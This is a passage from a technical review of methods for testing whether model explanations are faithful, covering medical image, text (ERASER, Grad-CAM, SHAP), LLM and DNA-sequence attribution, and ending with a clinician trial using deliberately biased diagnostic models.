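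A heatmap closer to the tumour would be more faithful only if the model relied on the tumour, and in this dataset it may not. Wallis and Buvat (2022), in *Clever Hans effect found in a widely used brain tumour MRI dataset*, classified the tumours with high accuracy without using any information from the tumours. They attribute this to how radiologists selected the slices. Pituitary tumours, for example, grow at the base of the brain, so a slice chosen to show one also shows the anatomy around it. A model can use that anatomy to classify the tumour without detecting it, and a faithful heatmap would then highlight the surrounding tissue.

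Consistency training does not rule this out, because a heatmap that highlights the same misleading anatomy before and after a flip is still consistent. The training changes the network, so the new model may depend more on the tumour. But the heatmap could also have moved even if that dependence did not increase, because a Grad-CAM cell over the tumour may contain information from the surrounding tissue.

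The results for pituitary tumours are hard to interpret. With ordinary training, the model identified 94.87 per cent of them correctly, but the highest point of the heatmap fell inside the tumour only 7.13 per cent of the time. The deletion score was 0.07, which is excellent. One interpretation is that the model relies on tissue outside the tumour and the heatmap shows this faithfully.

The scores for meningioma suggest a different interpretation, that the network may predict meningioma for any badly damaged scan. The insertion score was 0.96, so the network gave meningioma a probability close to 1 even when most of the scan was still missing. The deletion score was 0.69, so the probability stayed fairly high as the scan was removed. A network with this bias would produce both scores. It would also lose confidence in a pituitary tumour as soon as pixels were removed, whichever pixels they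 were. Akter and colleagues do not report scores for a random ranking, which would help to separate the two interpretations.

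## Text models: words people mark and words the model relies on

Plausibility is easier to measure for text than for medical scans, because anyone who reads English can underline the words that make a film review negative, while outlining a tumour takes a radiologist. One public dataset has human marks on about 550,000 pairs of sentences. Faithfulness is no easier to measure for text than for scans, because a tester still has to remove words and interpret how the model responds to what is left.

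### Human marks in ERASER

DeYoung and colleagues built the ERASER benchmark from seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for the correct answer. A token in the table is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark.

| Dataset | What the model has to decide | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a clinical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 |
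| BoolQ | The answer to a yes-or-no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 |
| FEVER | Whether a source text supports or refutes a claim | 327 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is correct | 303 |
| CoS-E | Which of five answers to a common-sense question is right | 28 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 |

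Which words people mark depends on the instructions as well as the text. In e-SNLI, annotators had to highlight at least one word in each sentence of a contradictory pair. If the pair was neither a contradiction nor an implication, they could highlight words only in the second sentence. An attribution that pointed to words in the first sentence of such a pair would disagree with the marks even if the model had relied on those words.

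In three of the datasets, the original annotators had marked enough evidence to justify the answer but not necessarily all of it. DeYoung and colleagues hired people to mark all the evidence in a sample of these texts, including medical professionals who spent an average of 31 minutes on each trial report. In the film reviews, the original marks covered about 7 per cent of the text and the complete marks covered about 19 per cent. The same attribution can therefore score differently depending on which set of marks is used.

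ERASER scores agreement with the marks separately from faithfulness. For methods that give every word a score, it goes down the ranking and records precision and recall against the marks. The area under the resulting curve is 1 for a perfect match. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency ignore the marks and depend only on how the model's confidence changes. These are the results on film reviews for a classifier built on BERT, an early transformer language model:

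| Ranking of words | Match with human marks (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention best matched the words readers marked on five of the seven datasets, but LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six, meaning that removing its top words lowered the model's confidence the most. LIME led on both measures for FEVER and e-SNLI. On CoS-E, LIME matched the marked words less well than a random ranking did (0.544 against 0.594), yet removing its top words lowered confidence three times as much as removing the random ranking's top words.

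Developers can also train a model to give more plausible explanations. Some models in ERASER first select a few words and then pass only those words to a second network, which makes the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues therefore treat such explanations as faithful by construction. This guarantee covers only the second network, because the selector may already have computed the answer and chosen words that signal it. On e-SNLI, training the selector on human marks raised its overlap score from 0.261 to 0.693, while the model's performance on the task rose only from 0.903 to 0.917.

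### One sentence, two explanations

*A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) shows heatmaps from six methods for a sentence from a film review: "Technically, the film is about as interesting as an insurance commercial." Most readers would probably mark "insurance commercial". Five of the six methods highlighted "technically".

Suppose a classifier has learned that reviewers often write "technically" just before a complaint. Its confidence that the review is negative might look like this (the figures are invented):

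| Words the model receives | Confidence in "negative" |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence | 0.95 |
| All except "insurance commercial" | 0.90 |
| All except "technically" | 0.35 |
| Only "insurance commercial" | 0.40 |
| Only "technically" | 0.85 |

An explanation that selects "insurance commercial" matches the reader's marks exactly but scores poorly on both comprehensiveness (0.05) and sufficiency (0.55). An explanation that selects "technically" has no overlap with the marks but scores better on both measures (0.60 and 0.10). A developer would learn more from the second explanation, because it is evidence that the model may misjudge "Technically, the film is superb".

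### What deletion does to a sentence

Deleting "insurance commercial" leaves a fragment that ends in "as interesting as an", which nobody would write. Other deletions leave a fluent sentence with a new meaning. If a tester removes six words to leave "Technically, the film is interesting", it is reasonable for the model's confidence in "negative" to fall, because the review now means something different.

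Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared five ways to remove a word:

- delete it
- replace it with a special mask token
- set its numerical representation to zero
- block the model's attention to it
- average the predictions over likely substitutes

They removed the same random words with each method and measured how far the accuracy of BERT and RoBERTa, a related model, fell. Accuracy fell least with the mask token and blocked attention. For RoBERTa on film reviews, plain deletion lowered accuracy by up to 4.72 percentage points more than blocked attention did. Averaging over substitutes, which sounds the most natural, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best option.

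Researchers working on images had already raised the problem of unnatural inputs. They usually argued that when a tester removes part of an input, the tester can't tell whether the prediction changed because information was lost or because the input was unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues find this argument too weak for a single trained model, because removing the words did change its prediction. They object instead that people take an explanation to reflect what the model learned from data, and the model's response to unnatural inputs may not reflect that.

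They imagine a model that classifies single words as positive or negative, and an explanation that replaces the word with a mask token. The training data never contained that token, so the model's response to it depends largely on chance factors such as the random starting weights. If two training runs produce models that both give "awful" a 0.98 probability of being negative, but one gives the mask token 0.5 and the other 0.9, then the importance of "awful", measured as the drop in probability, is 0.48 in the first model and 0.08 in the second, although both learned the same thing about the word.

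They remedy this by training the model on incomplete inputs. For each training text, they add a copy with the same label that keeps only 5 to 50 per cent of the words, chosen at random. Accuracy on complete texts fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on incomplete texts improved by up to 22.9 points. After this training, the choice of removal method made almost no difference.

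Explanations of the retrained models often scored much worse. Hase and colleagues tried many random sets of words and kept the best one. The comprehensiveness of the sets found this way was lower for the retrained models on every dataset, by up to 24.16 points. They conclude that unfamiliar inputs had inflated the earlier scores, because it is easier to find a deletion that pushes a model's confidence to 0 or 1 when the model was not trained on inputs with deleted words.

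This is good evidence that part of an ordinary comprehensiveness score is unrelated to the explanation. But the retrained model differs from the original, so a team that wants to rely on its explanations has to deploy the retrained one. The extra training may also change which words matter. For example, the classifier would learn to label "Technically, the film is interesting" negative whenever those words came from a negative review.

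In the same experiments, each attribution method had a budget of about 1,000 passes through the model. Random search beat LIME on sufficiency in 9 of 10 comparisons. This is weaker evidence against LIME than it appears, because random search selects words using the same score used to evaluate them.

### Agreement depends on the model and the task

Some researchers have tried to avoid deletion by checking whether a new method agrees with established ones. In 2019, Jain and Wallace rejected attention weights as explanations partly because the weights correlated poorly with other attributions. Neely and colleagues tested whether the established methods agree with one another, using a BiLSTM, which reads a text word by word in both directions, and DistilBERT, a small transformer.

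Their measure, Kendall's $\tau$, is the share of word pairs that two methods put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. A value of 0.868 means that about 93 per cent of pairs are in the same order, and 0.050 means about 53 per cent, which is close to chance. The table compares integrated gradients with DeepLIFT:

| Dataset | Task | BiLSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentiment of a sentence | 0.868 | 0.050 |
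| IMDb | Sentiment of a review | 0.733 | 0.143 |
| MNLI | Relation between two sentences | 0.498 | 0.215 |
| Quora | Whether two questions are duplicates | 0.291 | 0.063 |
| SNLI | Relation between two sentences | 0.246 | 0.096 |

A likely reason is that many attribution methods give identical scores for a linear model when they share a baseline. A BiLSTM that classifies the sentiment of one sentence may be close to linear, roughly adding up a score for each word. Comparing two sentences requires combinations of words, and a transformer mixes information between words in every layer. High agreement between methods may therefore reflect the simplicity of the model rather than the accuracy of the methods.

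Correlations over whole rankings also exaggerate disagreement. Words such as "the" and "an" have scores near zero, so their order is almost arbitrary. For the insurance sentence, the average correlation between methods was 0.01, although most of the heatmaps highlighted roughly the same words.

Neely and colleagues advise against using agreement to validate attention-based explanations. They suggest trying several methods and having people check which explanations fit their intuition. That would bring back the original problem, since readers would find "insurance commercial" intuitive whichever words the model used.

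### Explaining a long answer

A classifier returns one probability, but a large language model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token depends on the prompt and the tokens before it. To measure the effect of removing part of the prompt, a tester can either calculate how much less likely the original answer has become or let the model write a new answer and compare its meaning with the original's.

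*Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) takes the second approach, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. A separate program scores how strongly the new text implies the sentence under study. The final score is the score with only the selected source sentences kept, minus the score with those sentences removed.

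Removing text had a limited effect for every method, because the models could generate plausible text from what they had learned in training. If a prompt contains a biography of Marie Curie, deleting the line about her two Nobel Prizes may not change the output, since the model can supply that fact without the line. As with the fire alarm's two sensors, an unchanged output does not show that the model made no use of the line when it was there. The choice of comparison program also affected the results, since methods based on matching words gained an advantage from shared wording when the program measured similarity instead of implication.

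When a model reasons in steps, an attribution of its final answer alone may miss the parts of the prompt that influenced it. For example, if a prompt describes three boxes of four pens, and the model writes "12 pens" and then uses the 12 in its final answer, the attribution may credit the model's own "12" and miss the numbers in the prompt. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) instead traces the influence back through the intermediate text. It tests the results by deleting sentences and measuring how quickly the original output becomes less likely. On two question-answering datasets with Llama 3 8B and Qwen 3 8B, the graphs beat the simpler attribution in all 40 comparisons, by an average of 11 per cent.

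Soft removal, a newer alternative to deletion, hides each token at random with a probability based on its score. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the usual version favours methods whose scores are high on average. Suppose one method gives all ten words of a prompt a score of 0.9, and another gives 0.9 to two words and 0.1 to the other eight. The sufficiency test keeps nine words on average for the first method and 2.6 for the second. The first method will usually do better, although it does not distinguish between the words. It also has an advantage on the comprehensiveness test, which removes an average of nine words for the first method and 2.6 for the second.

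Huang and Chan correct this by raising each method's scores $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share $\pi$ of the $m$ words:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

With $\pi = 0.26$, the first method's scores all become 0.26, which amounts to a random choice, and the second method's scores don't change. In tests on Llama and Mistral models, no method dominated on sufficiency, but Huang and Chan's method did well on comprehensiveness.

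They also propose running the test in two ways. Letting the model redistribute its attention after a word is removed shows which words could be useful to it. Freezing attention at its original values shows which words contributed when the model processed the original text.

The bias may affect published rankings. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on film reviews and found DeepLIFT the most faithful and SHAP the most plausible. DeepLIFT's lead was clearest on soft-removal measures, so that lead may partly reflect the size of its scores.

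### Scores for features inside the model

An attribution can also score features inside a language model instead of words. These features can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the model's internal activity as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers try to match each feature to a recognisable idea. They can test the scores without deleting any words by changing a feature directly and observing the result.

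In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested SHAP using GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained a probe, a classifier that predicts the sentiment of film reviews from the features, and explained it with SHAP. They then increased each of 116 features inside GPT-2 and recorded how the probability of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word changed.

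| Score | Correlation with size of effect | Correlation with direction of effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| SHAP, neural network probe | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Integrated gradients, neural network probe | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410 |

SHAP gave a modest indication of how much a feature mattered but did not reliably show the direction of its effect. For the neural network probe, SHAP and the two gradient-based methods agreed with one another much more closely, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods was therefore poor evidence that they had identified what influences the language model.

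The result for direction is weaker evidence against SHAP than it seems, because the scores in the table are averages over 2,000 sentences. For a linear probe with weight $w_j$ on feature $j$, the average is

$$\Phi_j = w_j\,(\bar{x}_j - \mu_j)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the feature's mean activation in the test sentences and $\mu_j$ is its mean in 100 background sentences. Both sets come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to random. A feature with a weight of +2 gets −0.04 if the means are 0.30 and 0.32, and +0.04 if the background mean happens to be 0.28. The probe's weights have no such problem, and they predicted the direction much better.

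This cancellation affects scores for individual sentences less. Among the features active in a sentence, the scores still correlated only weakly with the direction of the effect, at 0.144 for the linear probe and 0.094 for the neural network. SHAP was explaining the probe, while the intervention tested GPT-2. Because the SHAP values for the linear probe are exact, at least part of the mismatch between scores and effects must come from the difference between the probe and the language model.

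Xie and Al-Moubayed also used sentences with a known change. When they added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral sentence, SHAP ranked a changed feature above an unchanged one 79 per cent of the time. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the figure was 52 per cent, close to chance. Zhou and colleagues had found a similar asymmetry with watermarks on bird photographs.

### Should faithfulness depend on training?

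Hase and colleagues changed a model's training so that tests on incomplete inputs would be meaningful. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, make such training part of the definition of faithfulness. Their team at Guide Labs sets two conditions. The first, agreement, is that the attribution predicts the effect of a stated intervention within a tolerance $\xi$:

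$$|\Delta \ell - \hat{\Delta} \ell| \le \xi$$

Here $\Delta\ell$ is the actual change in the model's output score and $\hat{\Delta}\ell$ is the change the attribution implies. The second condition, validity, is that the model's training covered the altered inputs. Suppose an attribution implies that masking the word "technically" lowers the score by 2.0, and the actual fall is 1.8. The attribution meets the first condition at a tolerance of 0.3, but it fails the second if the model's training data included no masked words.

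Their model, Steerling-8B, learned to write by filling in masked tokens, so masked inputs resemble its training data. Its average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

The definition is useful in practice because it requires a tester to name the intervention and the acceptable error. The second condition is harder to accept as part of faithfulness. If a score correctly predicts how an ordinary model responds to a deleted word, it describes that model accurately, even if the response is an accident of training. Such responses can matter because users submit damaged and incomplete text. Reporting the two conditions separately would preserve this information.

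Training on masks also teaches the model to infer hidden words from their surroundings. Masking a word therefore shows what the model does when the word is unknown, which can differ from what it does when the text never contained the word.

Steerling's own word scores do not clearly meet the definition. They come from integrated gradients, with the mask as the baseline. The model was trained on the two ends of the path from the mask to the word, but not on the numerical blends between them, although Madsen and colleagues describe the whole path as states the model was trained on. In its usual form, integrated gradients also moves all the words at once, so a word's score may differ from the effect of masking that word alone, as the fire alarm example showed.

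The model also makes its predictions through a layer of named and unnamed concepts, whose contributions and a remainder add up exactly to the output score. Sarpong and Commey point out that methods built to satisfy such a sum trivially pass a test of it. The sum also covers only the last step of the calculation, like the final grid of a chest X-ray network, and doesn't show which words activated a concept. Madsen and colleagues' four interpretability metrics all concern this concept layer, and none compares a word's score with how much the output changes when a mask replaces the word.

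## DNA sequence models: checks against planted patterns and laboratory mutations

Changing one letter of DNA produces another possible DNA sequence, whereas deleting a word from a sentence often leaves one that nobody would write. Biologists can also make the changed sequence in a laboratory and measure what it does. This allows checks on attributions that are not available for film reviews or X-rays.

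DNA is a string of the letters A, C, G and T. Proteins called transcription factors help control which genes a cell uses by binding to short patterns in the DNA called motifs. A typical model takes a sequence of a few hundred letters and predicts a laboratory measurement, such as whether a certain protein binds there or how accessible the DNA is in one type of cell. In the usual design, early layers detect patterns about the size of a motif, and later layers combine them (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026, *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*).

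An attribution gives every letter in a DNA sequence a score. A run of high scores suggests a motif, which biologists use to work out which protein controls a gene or which mutation might cause a disease. This only works if the scores reflect how the model makes its predictions and the model relies on the same sequence features as the cell. For example, a model may predict binding from the overall share of G and C in a region, and even a faithful attribution would then be little help in finding where the protein binds.

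The three main checks test different parts of this chain:

| Check | What it compares | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted motifs | The attribution with the known positions of the motifs | The attribution and the model together |
| Computed mutations | The attribution with the change in the model's output when a letter changes | The attribution against the model |
| Laboratory mutations | The model's predicted change with the change measured in cells | The model against nature |

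### Planted motifs

In the simplest known-answer test for DNA, researchers insert a motif into a random sequence of letters and train a network to detect it. Prakash, Shrikumar and Kundaje (2022) argue in *Towards More Realistic Simulated Datasets for Benchmarking Deep Learning Models* that this test is too easy, because real motifs work in combination and often have preferred positions.

Each positive example starts as a 400-letter region that is accessible in one of five human cell types. Software finds the motifs in the region. Shuffling the sequence then destroys any motif the software missed, and the known motifs are put back in their original places. The negative examples also contain motifs, taken from regions accessible only in other cell types, so a network has to learn which combinations and positions matter.

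Prakash and colleagues tested 19 versions of six types of attribution method by how highly they ranked the letters inside motifs. DeepLIFT generally did best, followed by in-silico mutagenesis, which changes each letter in turn and reruns the model. A method based on Grad-CAM did poorly, although it had done well in an earlier, simpler simulation where the network only had to detect one motif with a six-letter core, wherever it occurred. Grad-CAM gives a detected pattern the same weight at every position, which suits that task but not one where a motif's effect depends on its position and neighbours.

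DeepLIFT did better when the baselines were shuffled copies of the sequence rather than zeros, and the benefit levelled off after about 20 copies. Biologists now use this setting. *MORC3 represses a tandem repeat enhancer to regulate interferon*, for example, uses 20 shuffled copies to explain predictions of DNA accessibility.

An attribution method can score low on this test because of flaws in the model it explains. The networks ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 77 to 85 per cent of the time, so they may not have learned what every motif does. Prakash and colleagues suggest that in-silico mutagenesis may have lost points for correctly giving low scores to motifs that had no effect in their context.

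Motifs can also appear by chance. *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024) estimates that over 12 per cent of random backgrounds would contain a perfect match for a six-letter GATA motif. A method that highlights such a match would score lower even if the model relied on it, so researchers have to find the chance matches in their simulated sequences and either remove them or count them as motifs.

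### Changing every letter in the computer

In-silico mutagenesis replaces the letter at position $i$ with each of the three alternatives and averages the fall in the output:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{b \neq x_i}\big[f(x) - f(x_{i \to b})\big]$$

Here $x_{i \to b}$ is the sequence with letter $b$ at position $i$. If the output is 2.0 for the original sequence and 0.5, 1.1 and 1.4 for the three alternatives, the output falls by 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6, and the score is their average, 1.0. Scoring every position in a sequence of 400 letters takes 1,200 extra runs of the model.

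These scores measure exactly how the model responds to single mutations, so they can serve as a reference for faster methods. The review *Transformer models in genomics* considers such methods the closest to what an experimenter means by the effect of a mutation.

But in-silico mutagenesis, the reference here, changes only one letter at a time. Like occlusion, it can miss a motif that appears twice, and a single change may also be too small to disrupt a motif. Prakash and colleagues suggest that the second problem may explain why DeepLIFT found more of the planted letters, and they propose changing several neighbouring letters at once. A method that disagrees with in-silico mutagenesis could therefore still be right about which motifs the model used.

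### Changing every letter in the laboratory

Laboratory mutagenesis measures the same kind of change in living cells. *Saturation mutagenesis of twenty disease-associated regulatory elements at single base-pair resolution* (Kircher, Xiong and colleagues, 2019) reports these measurements for 20 regions linked to disease and one other region, each 187 to 601 letters long.

Kircher and colleagues copied each region with a process that makes occasional errors and attached random tags to identify the copies. They placed the copies next to a reporter gene on small rings of DNA called plasmids, and put the plasmids into cells. The more active a copy is, the more RNA the cell makes from its reporter gene. They calculated each copy's activity by dividing the number of RNA molecules with its tag by the number of DNA molecules with that tag. Because many copies had more than one mutation, they used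 a regression to estimate the effect of each mutation.

Of the 31,243 mutations measured, 15 per cent had a statistically significant effect. Among those, 63 per cent lowered activity, by a median of 24 per cent, and the rest raised it, by a median of 20 per cent. Most letters in a regulatory region can therefore change with little measurable effect, at least when they change one at a time.

Comparing the measured effects of laboratory mutations with the model's predicted changes tests the model. In-silico mutagenesis computes the model's response to each mutation exactly, so a disagreement with the laboratory result cannot be an attribution error. If a gradient or DeepLIFT score disagrees with the laboratory result, the attribution could be at fault, because the score may be wrong even when the model predicts the mutation's effect correctly.

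Two mutations near the start of the *TERT* gene are common in several cancers. If introducing one of them did not change a model's output, an attribution score of zero would describe the model accurately but mislead researchers about the mutation's role in cancer.

Laboratory measurements also have errors, which limit how well any model can match them. When Kircher and colleagues repeated the whole experiment for two regions, the results correlated with the originals at 0.97 and 0.96, but results for some other regions were less reproducible. Bose, Tovar and colleagues (2025) found in *Massively parallel reporter assay reveals promoter-, position-, and strand-specific effects* that the measured activity of a piece of DNA also depends on how researchers arrange the plasmid around it.

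Nagai and colleagues add that different experiments have different biases, so a model trained on one kind of measurement may disagree with measurements of another kind without being wrong about the biology. They also warn that most models learn from natural genomes, which contain few of the possible mutations. A model that predicts unseen parts of the genome well may still predict poorly for mutated sequences. A misleading explanation may therefore come from the model's poor generalisation rather than from the attribution method.

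### Noise from the way software encodes DNA

Gradient methods have a further problem with DNA. Software encodes each letter as four numbers, such as (1, 0, 0, 0) for A and (0, 1, 0, 0) for C. The four numbers always add up to 1, so training does not constrain what the network does when they add up to anything else. But a gradient measures what happens when one number changes slightly and the other three stay the same, which changes the sum.

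Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, showed that this adds noise to attributions. To see why, take a network $f$ and build a second one by adding a term for one position:

$$f(x) + c\,(x_A + x_C + x_G + x_T - 1)$$

The bracket is 0 for every real DNA sequence, so both networks make the same predictions on all of them. But all four derivatives at that position are larger by $c$ in the second network, and $c$ can have any value.

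The correction subtracts the average of the four derivatives at each position $l$ from each of them:

$$G^{\text{corrected}}_{l,a} = G_{l,a} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{b} G_{l,b}$$

If the gradient at one position is (0.9, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), the average is 0.6, and subtracting it gives a corrected gradient of (0.3, −0.1, −0.1, −0.1). If the letter there is A, its score falls from 0.9 to 0.3. The gap between A and each other letter is still 0.4, so the estimated effect of a mutation stays the same. The correction matters when comparing positions. If the gradient is (0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6), the uncorrected score of 0.6 makes the letter look important, although the gradient implies that swapping it for another would change nothing, and the correction lowers the score to 0.

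Majdandzic and colleagues measured the angle between gradients and the surface on which the four numbers add up to 1. The angle was above 60 degrees at about 5 to 15 per cent of positions and above 30 degrees at about 20 to 40 per cent. In the worked example it is about 74 degrees.

They tested the correction on 20,000 synthetic sequences of 200 letters with planted motifs, training each of four network designs 50 times. The correction brought the scores closer to the planted motifs for plain gradients, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over several baselines. They show the gains in plots and call them "substantial", but an earlier workshop paper on the method, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models*, calls them "small, but significant".

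The evidence from real data is weaker. In ten experiments on protein binding, the correct attributions were unknown, so Majdandzic and colleagues compared each network's gradients with the average over 50 networks. The correction helped most at positions with large angles. However, averaging removes only the noise that differs between networks, so any error they share remains. Majdandzic and colleagues also show clearer motifs in several other models, but they chose those examples partly because the corrected versions looked compelling, so the examples don't show the typical gain.

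The correction takes one line of code, and Majdandzic and colleagues rarely saw it make an attribution look worse. In-silico mutagenesis doesn't need the correction because it runs the model only on sequences made of real DNA letters.

Subtracting the average also leaves another source of noise in place. Integrated gradients moves from a shuffled baseline to the real sequence through blends of letters, such as (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) for half A and half C. These values add up to 1 but don't represent any real DNA letter. Prakash and colleagues found that the model's output could behave erratically along this path, and that integrated gradients sometimes did worse than the simpler gradient times input.

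### Evaluations of current genomic models

Few biologists run any of these checks. In *Position*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 genomics papers that mention interpretable machine learning. In 86 per cent, the researchers had used only one explanation method. Nearly half relied on visual inspection to validate the explanations, and 2.81 per cent did laboratory experiments.

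Zhou, Huang and Li then compared five methods on three recent DNA models: DNABERT-2, HyenaDNA and Nucleotide Transformer v3. Each model predicted where five transcription factors bind. The methods were DeepLIFT, integrated gradients, in-silico mutagenesis, LIME and the categorical Jacobian, which measures how changing one position affects the model's predictions at other positions.

The highest average rank correlation between two methods was 0.373, for in-silico mutagenesis and LIME. Correlations over whole rankings exaggerate disagreement, so the 20 highest-scoring letters give a better comparison. DeepLIFT and integrated gradients agreed most on these letters. Their two lists had an intersection over union of 0.494, or about 13 shared letters out of 20, which is considerable agreement.

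On deletion and insertion tests with Nucleotide Transformer, integrated gradients did best for most but not all of the proteins. How well the methods found the known motifs depended heavily on the protein. All five found much of the motif for CTCF, with median overlaps above 0.5. For MAX and GATA1 the medians were about 0.2 to 0.4, and for SP1 and TBP nearly all overlaps were close to zero. Zhou, Huang and Li attribute the near-zero overlaps to explanations that reflect a region's general letter composition instead of the motif.

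Han and Kim (2026), in *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors*, offer a different explanation. They trained their own models for the same five proteins and applied integrated gradients. They also calculated how much overlap an attribution would achieve by chance. For a motif of length $L$ and a randomly placed window of the same length in a sequence of $N$ letters, the expected overlap is

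$$\pi = \frac{L}{N - L + 1}$$

With $N = 512$, this is 0.039 for CTCF's 19-letter motif and 0.020 for MAX's 10-letter motif. The real chance level is higher because the sequences are centred on binding sites, which puts the motifs near the middle. Han and Kim rescale the overlap $s$ as $(s - \pi)/(1 - \pi)$, so that 0 means chance and 1 means a perfect match.

In the table, the chance level accounts for the motifs' positions, and the range covers three to five training runs. The last column shows how much better the network separated bound from unbound sequences than a classifier that only counts short letter combinations.

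| Protein | Overlap with motif | Chance level | Rescaled score, range over runs | Network's lead over letter counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTCF | 0.586 | 0.070 | 0.50 to 0.68 | 0.319 |
| GATA1 | 0.502 | 0.044 | 0.27 to 0.49 | 0.240 |
| MAX | 0.339 | 0.036 | 0.28 to 0.33 | 0.202 |
| TBP | 0.013 | 0.053 | −0.02 to 0.01 | 0.095 |
| SP1 | 0.009 | 0.048 | −0.02 to 0.00 | 0.094 |

For TBP and SP1, the simple classifier did almost as well as the network, so the network had little need to learn the motif. Han and Kim conclude that the network did not use the motif, so the attribution did not fail by missing it. If they are right, the scores may be faithful to the model even though they are useless for finding where the protein binds.

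It is plausible that the TBP network ignores the motif, as Han and Kim argue, but one of their supporting tests is less convincing. They take as further evidence that the network gave random sequences a higher average score than real binding regions (0.983 against 0.745). But the MAX network also scored random sequences almost as high as real ones (0.861 against 0.873), and integrated gradients still found MAX's motif far more often than chance.

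Han and Kim also present GATA1 as a reported failure that becomes a success after correction. But Zhou, Huang and Li had already found similar overlaps for GATA1 and MAX, and the two proteins' ranges overlap in the table. The firm result is that the method found three motifs and missed two.

The GATA1 range also shows how much an explanation can depend on the training run. The first three runs gave scores of 0.48 to 0.49, and two more gave 0.32 and 0.27, although the model's accuracy hardly changed. A biologist who trained the network once could not have known which of these scores to expect.

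CTCF had the best overlap with the motif but the worst result on the deletion test. Han and Kim replaced letters with N, the symbol for an unknown letter, starting with the highest-scoring ones. The average prediction fell from 0.676 to 0.555 after 32 replacements, then rose to 0.767 after 128. For a blank sequence, with every letter replaced, the model still gave 0.596, which counts as a prediction that CTCF binds. A deletion score cannot measure faithfulness when the model predicts binding for a blank sequence. Running the model once on a blank sequence shows whether it has this problem. For MAX, that prediction was 0.032, so the test was usable.

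Deletion scores are also hard to compare between models. HyenaDNA uses single letters as tokens, but DNABERT-2 groups letters into longer tokens, and each N that hides a letter can break up a group. Hiding 50 letters of a 512-letter sequence raised the number of tokens from about 112 to 186. Part of the change in DNABERT-2's output may therefore come from the new grouping rather than the missing letters.

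## Diagnosis: what clinicians do with heatmaps from sound and biased models

Chapagai and colleagues found that the position of a heatmap on a chest X-ray was a poor guide to whether the model was right. But their test used a simple computed measure, and a doctor may notice more, because a doctor can recognise what lies under the coloured area and knows the patient's history. Regulators also hope that clinicians can judge a model's output. According to Malcom and Smith, in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI transparent or explainable so that clinicians can review it.

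An explanation that supports this kind of review should make doctors more willing to accept good advice and less willing to accept bad advice. If it makes them more willing to accept both, it increases over-reliance, which means following wrong advice when their own judgement would have been better. A trial can detect the difference only if some of the advice is wrong and the researchers know which.

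### A model with a planted bias

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan ran such a trial with deliberately biased models and published it in JAMA in 2023. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The Hospitalist reported that 226 of them, chosen at random, saw the models' predictions with explanations, and the other 231 saw only the predictions.

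The clinicians read vignettes (short case descriptions) of real patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they judged three possible causes separately: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct. A clinician who diagnosed both pneumonia and heart failure in a patient with only pneumonia would get two of the three judgements right. Tossing a coin for each cause would give an accuracy of about 50 per cent. On vignettes without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was about 73 per cent.

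Six further vignettes came with a model's predictions, according to AHRQ PSNet (2024), a US government patient-safety site. Some predictions came from a reasonably accurate standard model and others from biased models, one of which predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. The explanation was a heatmap on the chest X-ray. For the age-biased model, it highlighted areas of low bone density, which is common in old age but is not a sign of pneumonia. Anyone who could interpret the heatmap could therefore see the model's fault.

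The table shows the change in accuracy from the baseline, in percentage points. The last figure comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) and the others from Malcom and Smith.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

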